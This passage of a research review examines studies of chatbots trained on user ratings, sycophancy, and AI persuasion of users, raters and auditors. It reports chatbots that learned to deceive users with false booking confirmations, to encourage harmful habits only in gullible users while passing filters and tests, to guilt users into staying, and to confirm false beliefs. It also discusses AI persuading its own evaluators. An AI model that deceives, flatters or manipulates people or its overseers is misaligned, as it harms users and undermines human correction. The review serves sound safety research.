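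The case that users came to depend on GPT-4o is stronger than the case that it changed their preferences. Some users said GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression, and people in that position have a reason to defend the model whatever its faults. Their testimony is still useful, because they may also know best what a replacement lacks. But their dependence doesn't show that OpenAI's training rewarded attachment.

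The protest influenced later models. In its retirement notice, OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust a model's warmth and enthusiasm. The notice included no figures on whether the warmer models were also more sycophantic.

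## Do users reward the behaviour their ratings should catch?

OpenAI changed several things at once in April 2025, so the episode can't show the effect of thumbs ratings alone. Williams and colleagues had studied that effect the year before by training chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They chose situations where they expected users to approve of bad behaviour, so their results show what can happen but not how often it does. Later studies of real people suggest that users reward some harmful answers but not all.

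### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model. In each round, it talked to users played by other language models, which also rated its answers. The researchers then retrained it to imitate the conversations with especially good ratings and avoid those with especially bad ones. They repeated this with the retrained model until ratings stopped rising. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings because it needs only a rating of each answer, not a comparison between answers.

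The four settings had about 128,000 opening situations in total. In the therapy setting, clients described an urge to steal, take drugs or become violent, and the chatbot learned to encourage them, sometimes with practical advice. The political chatbot learned to endorse its users' views. The booking assistant learned to respond to tool failures by falsely confirming bookings, asking for more details as if it had never tried to book, or talking the user out of the trip. For instance, it asked one user whether she really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

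In the last setting, users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic.

The ratings failed for different reasons. The booking assistant could fool any sensible user, because the user couldn't see the error message and rated the assistant before reaching the airport. The therapy client saw everything the chatbot did and approved of it.

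### One client in fifty

Most real therapy clients would presumably object to a therapist who encouraged them to steal, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the clients "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Background notes hinted that these clients were gullible or dependent and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of clients were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those clients and give everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even if the notes did not mention gullibility, as long as they distinguished the two groups in some other way.

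A simplified example shows why training favours a chatbot that treats gameable clients differently. Suppose that 2% of clients are gameable and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of sound advice. A chatbot that always gives sound advice has a 98% approval rate, and one that always encourages has 2%. A chatbot that can tell the clients apart and gives each group what it approves of reaches 100%. The developer sees approval rise by two points, which looks like an ordinary improvement. An auditor who reads 20 conversations at random has only about a one in three chance ($1-0.98^{20}$) of finding even one with a gameable client.

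Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### Safety data, filters and tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

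The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. Filtering often helped, but no version they tried worked best in every setting. With filtering, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings and learned instead to steer users away from booking, which is harder for a judge to recognize as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, the judge could identify most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave badly, apparently from borderline conversations the judge let through.

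Standard tests would not have warned a developer. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of therapy clients were gameable, the scores did not differ. Those tests contain no gameable therapy clients, so they can't show how a chatbot treats them. Adding safety examples improved the scores of therapy chatbots that were still harmful. A better check is to read the model's answers to the kinds of prompts used in its training, but only the developer can easily do that.

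The researchers also asked one of the therapy chatbots to write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified encouraging a harmful habit by appealing to the client's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so this is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate. But it suggests that an auditor who relied on the reasoning would find justifications for the behaviour more often than admissions of manipulation.

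The main limitation is that no real people took part. Repeatedly releasing a chatbot that might be getting worse would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Williams and colleagues argue that the 2% result makes it less important that the average simulated user be realistic, since a small minority of real users who rate this way would be enough. That is a fair point about the incentive, but real users' vulnerabilities may be harder to infer from what they write, and their ratings less consistent, so a model might need far more data to find them. Williams and colleagues also cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence from human raters, but later criticism has weakened that evidence.

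They found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. But when they trained over longer conversations of up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to unstable training. The experiments are therefore evidence about influence that raises ratings almost immediately.

### How people rate advice that takes their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a milder harm in real people. When someone describes a quarrel and asks for advice, a chatbot can make her feel better by taking her side. The researchers first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster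 to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effects of such advice. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had ruled against the poster, then read a reply that supported either them or the forum's ruling. In the last, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a supportive or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower average scores were with the supportive version.

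| Participants' answers | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the advice | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

The advice also affected what people wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read critical advice, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read supportive advice. In the remaining experiment, some participants were told that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had. They rated the advice more highly when they thought a person had written it, but supportive advice influenced their judgement about equally in both cases, so knowing that advice comes from an AI does not seem to protect people from its influence.

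These results show the problem with ratings. Users rate advice after reading it, when it may already have changed what they think of their own conduct. If a chatbot has persuaded a user that she owes nobody an apology, she has no reason to rate it lower for saying so.

The contrast between the chatbots exaggerates the effect, though. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Nobody had judged who was at fault in these real conflicts, so the critical chatbot probably condemned some people who had done nothing wrong and had good reason to rate it badly. This objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, where the forum had ruled against the poster. But neither experiment included a neutral adviser, so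 the higher ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a preference for flattery. Participants also gave their ratings immediately, before any conflict could have got worse.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a chatbot's answers a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rates (1 would be perfect). The paper warns that the score mainly captures positive tone, and recommends using it only alongside separate checks of factual accuracy and safety.

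### Ratings of real conversations

Anthropic has studied ratings that people chose to give in everyday use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which the company's chatbot, Claude, might disempower a user by distorting her beliefs, substituting its moral judgement for hers, or taking over decisions that depend on her values. The lead author, Mrinank Sharma, also led the 2023 study of what raters prefer.

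Severe cases were rare. A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found a severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common of the three kinds of risk, in about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Claude often created these risks by confirming what users already suspected. For example, some users described everyday events as signs of a plot against them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED".

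The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so low ratings in one area, such as programming, don't explain it.

When a conversation contained signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings depended on the type of harm. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. In the unrated sample, most such users went on believing it, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Users who seemed to have acted against their own values gave far fewer thumbs-up. Typical cases in the unrated sample involved people who sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and then regretted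 it, with "it wasn't me" a common complaint.

The low ratings for regretted actions partly result from the method. The classifier often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and someone who has just complained about Claude's advice is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The classifier also missed users who regretted their actions later and never returned to the conversation. The high ratings for false beliefs are harder to attribute to the method, and are what we would expect if the users did not know anything had gone wrong.

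The data can't show whether the disempowering parts of a conversation caused its good rating. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. The people who give ratings may also change. Disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, and Sharma and colleagues suggest this may be partly because better models gave users fewer basic failures to complain about. Personal conversations would then make up a larger share of the ratings, even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

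Users' preferences don't necessarily affect a model's training. To test whether they do, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then picked the answers that scored highest on a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. This selection did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The reward model did not score disempowering answers much higher, as raw thumbs ratings might have, but it didn't reliably score them lower either.

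### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Some companies sell chatbots as friends or romantic partners. When a user says goodbye, such a chatbot can try to keep her talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how six of these apps respond. A language model played the user and, after four replies from the app, said something like "I think I'll log off now". Two coders read 1,200 of the apps' replies, 200 from each app, and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics, one of which is to suggest that the user is hurting the chatbot by leaving.

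This part of the study used a simulated user, so it shows what the apps wrote but not how people react to it. It also doesn't show that the companies trained their chatbots to behave this way. It does illustrate how usage can be a poor guide to ratings. Someone who stays for ten minutes to console a chatbot adds ten minutes to the company's usage figures, even if she resents it and would have pressed thumbs-down. A company that trains on time spent could reward a tactic that its users dislike.

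### Users who notice the flattery

Some users recognize flattery and resent it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, written in the second half of 2025. They estimate that 9.46% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy, especially about chatbots that endorse harmful thoughts or poor decisions. Other users were merely irritated by praise at the start of every answer. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy and counted the concerns with word lists, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many ChatGPT users are worried.

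Users who detected this behaviour relied on information from outside the original answer. One person building a startup deliberately suggested bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Others asked a second chatbot, pretended to be somebody else, or reworded the same question and got contradictory answers. A programmer can run the code she is given, but a person who asks whether she was unfair to her sister has no such test. Another chatbot may well take her side too.

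Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did not seem to notice flattery easily. Those who used the supportive chatbot mentioned objectivity about as often as those who used the critical one, and some called the supportive one "fair" or "honest". Each participant used only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with.

Some users recognize sycophancy and don't object to it. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers as emotional support, and the researchers argue against trying to eliminate sycophancy entirely. However, some users in the same discussions compared their need for ChatGPT's approval to an addiction. A thumbs-up on an affirming answer may therefore reflect a real benefit or a dependence, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

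### Chatbots that remember their users

Many assistants now store notes about their users and use those notes in later conversations. The notes give the model the kind of information it usually lacks about a paid rater. They can also make the model more sycophantic without further training.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages from invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message. Adding the profile made the models agree inappropriately 6.97 percentage points more often on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

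The models also agreed more with users who seemed less open to disagreement. Without any profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who showed little openness, compared with 14.0% from users who showed a lot.

That study used artificial users, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Of the kinds of context tested, memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models reflected a user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately.

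Part of the problem is what memory systems leave out. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view, and later asked the model a question on the same subject. They measured how often a model that would otherwise have answered correctly repeated the user's mistake. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation. When it had only notes from a commercial memory system, the rate was 41.2%, 34.3% or 18.1%, depending on the system. On scientific and medical questions, the rate stayed below 4% with all three systems.

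The memory systems tended to record the user's opinion but drop the chatbot's objections to it. Suppose a user says it is fine to read her partner's messages and the chatbot disagrees. If the system stores only her opinion, the chatbot may later treat it as settled. When the simulated users admitted their mistakes, the systems usually recorded this, and the rate for the worst system fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Bensal and colleagues also reduced the problem by storing the chatbot's side of the conversation or a summary of the whole exchange. This kind of sycophancy is therefore partly an engineering fault that developers can fix without changing how they collect ratings.

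None of these memory experiments trained a model on users' ratings. If a developer trained a model on ratings and also gave it user profiles, the profiles could help it learn which users reward flattery, much as the background notes did in the simulated therapy sessions. That combination may be riskier than either practice alone.

### Harms that ratings catch and harms that they reward

A user's rating can catch a harm if she discovers it before she rates the answer and still objects to it. Many chatbot faults meet both conditions. Users can mark down a program that doesn't run, embarrassing praise, or a drafted message that has already caused an argument. Ratings help correct such faults, and a developer who ignored them would make a worse product.

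The false booking confirmation fails this test only because of timing. The user would object if she knew, and she will find out when she tries to travel, but by then her approval has already been used in training. A false belief or an undeserved verdict in her favour is harder to correct, because she may never find out. The Anthropic data and the advice experiments both suggest that people rate such answers higher than average, or higher than critical alternatives, and believe they have been well served.

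Ratings from careful users offer limited protection to everyone else. If a model gives every user the same kind of answer, the majority's disapproval can outweigh the approval of a vulnerable few. But if the model can tell the two groups apart, it can show those answers only to the vulnerable users, so the majority never sees them and can't rate them poorly.

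## How large and lasting are AI's effects on opinion, and do they limit influence on evaluators?

Correction might survive biased ratings if AI systems can't move people very far. Experiments on persuasion offer some support for this hope. Most of them ask people for an opinion, usually a political one, before and after a chat with an AI model. The optimistic argument runs as follows:

1. A conversation with an AI moves people's opinions by only a few points on average.
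2. Most of the effect fades within months.
3. In ordinary use people rarely have such conversations, so the small effects don't build up.
4. People who evaluate AI systems are no easier to move than people who answer questions about politics.
5. So an AI system can't change its evaluators' judgement enough to spoil correction.

Two recent essays support the third premise. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence on the world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that this has happened. Neither essay is about evaluators, though Tadepalli mentions the fear that an AI could escape human control by talking people into acting for it.

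### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. On average, the conversations raised agreement with the position by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

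Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether this extends to elections. Before national votes in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations shifted candidate preference more than video advertisements usually do. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a warning evidently doesn't cancel the effect. That knowledge also made the setting different from a real campaign.

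Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, they competed again and still lost by about 4 points.

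An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), seems to contradict this. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. But its search ended in May 2025, and several of the studies tested GPT-3 with single written messages. The result also means that AI moved people about as much as other people did, not that it had no effect.

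So "a few points" is too low an estimate for a conversation devoted to one issue. The average also doesn't show how many people change sides. Among participants in the 2026 experiments who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various human persuaders.

### How much of the effect lasts

The best-known evidence that AI persuasion can last comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). People described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo spent three rounds answering the evidence they gave for it. Their belief fell more than that of people who discussed something else with the AI, by 16.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. Follow-ups with participants in the first experiment, ten days and two months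 later, found no significant change in belief since the conversation.

*Science* has since attached a warning to the paper. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues posted a corrected dataset in September 2026. It covers 2,044 people and still shows belief falling by about 20%, with the effect present two months later. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

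Opinions on policies and candidates have proved less stable. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third remained after more than a month. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the contest between AI and human persuaders 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

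Studies of other kinds of change have found little or no fading, though only over two weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), which followed 400 people, a conversation with an AI made participants more willing to admit they might be wrong, and the gain was the same 14 days later. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was slightly larger after two weeks than at first. That study had only about 50 participants, so the increase may be due to chance.

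| What the AI tried to change | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | All |
| Views on policy (2025 experiments) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Preference between candidates | Over 1 month | About a third |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Views on policy (2026 experiments) | 5–10 months | About 14% |

Conspiracy beliefs stayed down for two months, while views on policy had mostly returned to where they started after one, so time alone can't explain the difference. A plausible reason is that people who learn that their main evidence was false rarely hear anything to restore it, whereas they keep hearing arguments on both sides of political questions in the news. If so, the second premise holds for contested opinions but not for every belief, and a false belief about how well an AI system works might last, as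 the change in conspiracy beliefs did.

### What makes a model persuasive, and the cost in accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, telling the model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Further training on persuasion made it as much as 51% more persuasive. Giving the model information about the participant so it could tailor its arguments, a common worry about AI, had a much smaller effect, adding less than half a point.

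One of the training methods closely resembles RLHF. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, the same level as a version of GPT-4o. The method needed only records of who had changed their minds, not instructions about which tactics work. The gain was much smaller for leading commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies differ less from one another.

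The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, with 29.7% of its claims inaccurate.

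Making false claims doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Persuasion depended on the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims apparently runs short of true ones. Listeners are poor at detecting the false ones. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

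The loss of accuracy is partly avoidable. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report experiments with 3,996 Americans in which models that argued for a conspiracy theory could substantially raise belief in it. Adding an instruction to give only accurate information sharply reduced this effect, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy.

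### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an agenda

In all of these experiments, people took part in conversations that the researchers had set up to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 registered American voters used it for about four weeks before the experiment began.

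For the next eight weeks, some participants had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instruction limited it to a sentence or two, and only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or money. The other participants had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive chat about basic income.

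Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The effect of hidden persuasion was less than a third of the shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured after people used X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks.

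Much of the difference arose because the assistant had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier chats suggested the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

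This is good evidence for the third premise. Participants rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers. But the instruction was deliberately restrained, it concerned one issue, and nobody had trained the models to be persuasive. The experiment also shows why a lack of visible cases is weak evidence against small effects. Even with 2,566 people in the final survey, Velez and colleagues couldn't distinguish the 1-point change in the vote from zero.

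### When a few points change the result

A small shift matters most when opinion is almost evenly split. Suppose 100 raters compare an honest answer with a flattering one, and the flattery sways three who would otherwise have chosen the honest answer.

| | Choices without the shift (honest–flattering) | Choices with the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Close question | 52–48 | 49–51 |
| Clear question | 70–30 | 67–33 |

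A large majority still prefers the honest answer to the clear question, but on the close question the majority now prefers the other answer. Training can then enlarge the difference. Under the usual formula for reward models, the honest answer's lead on the close question changes from about +0.08 to −0.04. If the chatbot starts by giving each kind of answer half the time and the optimization strength is 10, the formula discussed by Shapira and colleagues implies that it would end up answering the close question honestly 69% of the time without the shift and 40% with it. It would answer the clear question honestly more than 99% of the time in either case.

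Hiring more raters doesn't remove a shift that affects them all in the same direction. Unrelated mistakes largely cancel, so chance typically moves the result by about 5 percentage points with 100 raters but by only half a point with 10,000. A shared 3-point shift stays at 3 points however many raters there are. Elections have some protection because rival campaigns push voters in opposite directions. Raters who judge one company's chatbot all read answers from the same model, and if it has a persuasive habit, nobody may be arguing the other side.

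AI's effect on opinion also varies between people, which an average doesn't show. Costello, Pennycook and Rand estimated that their AI reduced conspiracy belief by between 6.6 and 20.5 points depending on the kind of person, with larger effects among those who trusted AI more. Users who choose to rate a chatbot may well trust it more than most people do. And a system that can tell its users apart, like the simulated therapy chatbot of Williams and colleagues, can concentrate on those who are easiest to win over.

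Repeated contact could make up for fading. Suppose that each conversation moves someone by $a$ points and that a share $r$ of the accumulated shift is left when the next one takes place. After many conversations the total approaches

$$\frac{a}{1-r}.$$

With a 10-point effect and 40% left after a month, monthly conversations would hold a person about 17 points from where she started. The formula assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful, since people may tire of an argument or may already have accepted as much of it as they will. Velez and colleagues found no clear growth in the effect over eight weeks, but their participants saw brief mentions rather than full conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data for studying it, collected from people who discussed one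 topic with the same AI over four weeks.

### Why voters are an imperfect guide to raters

The fourth premise is the weakest because a rater's task differs from a voter's in several ways, some of which make influence easier. An AI needs a rater's approval only until the rater submits the rating, whereas a change in a voter's opinion must last until polling day to affect an election. For most ratings, then, the relevant effect is the one measured right after the conversation, and how quickly it fades makes little difference.

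Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and had either an AI or a professional fundraiser ask them to give some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. When participants received another £1 some months later, neither effect was detectable, but the charity had already received the first donations.

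Chatbots can similarly influence shopping choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored product when a chatbot merely listed sponsored products first. When the chatbot actively promoted them, 55.5% did, even though the products were labeled "Sponsored" and the researchers had warned participants about the promotion. People who had been persuaded valued their choices at least as much as those who had not, so asking about satisfaction would not have revealed a problem.

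Costello and colleagues' 2026 conspiracy experiments also found that misleading people didn't lower their opinion of the AI. Participants whose AI had promoted a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative than those whose AI had argued against one, and reported more trust in AI. The participants were initially unsure about the theory, and nobody trained a model on their answers. But a developer who used such ratings as a reward would favour the model that misled people.

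Raters are also easier to reach than voters. The hidden persuader in the field experiment failed largely because its subject seldom came up. A rater has to read the model's answer on the subject she is judging, so the model always has a chance to influence her. Raters may still be swayed less than people in an open conversation about politics, since many read only one or two short answers. An auditor's long questioning of a system is more like such a conversation.

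Subtle persuasion may even earn higher ratings than open persuasion. Velez and colleagues took messages that had led their assistant to mention basic income and generated a second, openly persuasive reply to each. A reward model trained on people's preferences scored the original, subtler reply higher in 67% of pairs. Training on approval may therefore discourage open persuasion without discouraging the subtle kind. The test didn't include replies with no persuasion, so it can't show whether subtle persuasion itself lowers a reply's score.

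Other differences make raters harder to influence. A rater can often run a program, check a source or compare the answer with a reference, whereas a voter can't look up whether basic income is a good idea. In the conspiracy experiments, later corrections reversed the false beliefs. Similarly, in the rerun of the study by Wen and colleagues, better access to the facts removed the signs that the model was exploiting its judge. Checking protects raters least on tasks such as personal advice or long technical reports, where it is slow or impossible.

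Evaluators can also limit how much a system tells them. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted their AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. An auditor who allows a system only short written answers might gain similar protection but would learn less about the system.

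Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with bad aims could persuade the people who audit it, but their participants judged policies and charities. A direct test would give auditors the same faulty work, some with the AI's defence of it and some without, and count how many in each group approve it. Running the test with and without access to independent evidence would show how much that evidence protects the auditors.

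## Which influences on a person's preferences are legitimate?

A developer who tried to protect people's judgement by stopping AI systems from changing it at all would also rule out legitimate influence. The chatbot that argued people out of conspiracy theories changed their minds, as any good teacher does. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises. Its whole purpose is to change what pupils believe. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation, as some researchers have proposed, would make the maths program and almost every other system that deals with people count as manipulative.

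Some acceptable influence changes what people want as well as what they believe. *Constructive Alignment* points to schools that teach fairness and self-control, and to public health campaigns against smoking. A therapist may help a client stop wanting to drink.

### When the earlier and later selves disagree

In their 2024 work on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. After exercising, she has more energy and wants the trainer to nudge her every time, even when she is tired and will object.

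This case has the same mathematical structure as that of Bob, whom a recommender could turn into a conspiracy theorist. In both, the earlier self rejects the influence and the later self always wants it. A rule based only on how each self scores the system's actions must therefore treat Diana and Bob alike, though many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. The scores omit relevant facts, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true. Designers could add some of these facts to the model, but Carroll and colleagues doubt they could ever add them all. Even nudging Diana is open to dispute, since she may have a right to be left in peace.

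Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous. Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the average total score that one possible version of the person, $\theta$, would give to what happens under a policy $\pi$. A case is normatively ambiguous if no policy has the highest score for every $\theta$ that the system could bring about. These versions include ones that only manipulation would produce, so the definition doesn't imply that every version deserves an equal say.

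### The reluctant poet

A person can disagree with their future self even when no one has deceived them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

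Suppose the assistant has twelve months. It spends the first month getting Derek started, and that month scores 0. The ambitious Derek gives each later month of poetry 10 points, and the unhappy poet gives each of those months −10. If the assistant leaves him alone, every month scores 0.

If the scores Derek gives while ambitious count throughout, a year of poetry is worth 110 points, so the assistant should get him to write poetry and keep him at it, however miserable he becomes. If each month counts as Derek feels it at the time, the same year is worth −110, and the assistant should leave him alone, with his ambition unfulfilled. If only his final judgement counts, the assistant should encourage him to write until the last month and then stop, so that he gives up poetry, becomes ambitious again, and approves of the eleven unhappy months when he looks back.

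Carroll and colleagues think the assistant should leave Derek alone, because it seems wrong to make someone constantly unhappy for the sake of a goal he no longer has. They acknowledge that this is a value judgement. Someone who thinks an achievement can be worth unhappiness could reply that Derek accepted that unhappiness in advance.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give a system when people's preferences can change.

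| Objective | Idea | Similar training | A case that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Score each moment by the person's preferences at that moment | Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement | Over three or more steps, converting Bob pays |
| Final | Let the person at the end score everything | RLHF, where raters judge an answer after reading it | Converting Bob pays even in a single step |
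| Initial | Let the person at the start score everything | Learning a reward model once, then optimizing it over long interactions | Derek becomes an unhappy poet |
| Natural-shift | Use the preferences the person would have had without the system | Experimental recommenders that discourage unnatural shifts | Derek would have kept his ambition, so the system still makes him a poet |
| Constrained | Maximize real-time reward, but leave the person's development as it would have been | None; the paper proposes it | A tutor may not help a pupil come to enjoy maths |
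| Myopic | Count only the next step, as the person scores it now | Most recommenders in use; RLHF on single replies | Clickbait wins the next click and loses the user's trust |
| Privileged | Choose one version of the person as the correct judge | Methods that try to remove biases from people's feedback | Someone must choose the version, and choosing the ambitious Derek makes him unhappy |
| Unambiguously desirable | Act only if every version prefers the result to having no system | None; the paper proposes it | Tired Diana objects, so the trainer never helps her |

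RLHF appears twice because the comparison depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, the rater judges only after the whole answer has had its effect on her, so the training resembles the final objective. If the whole answer is one step, the training looks myopic. The matches between objectives and real training methods are all approximate.

The last objective is the only one that permits influence while protecting every version of the person. It requires that

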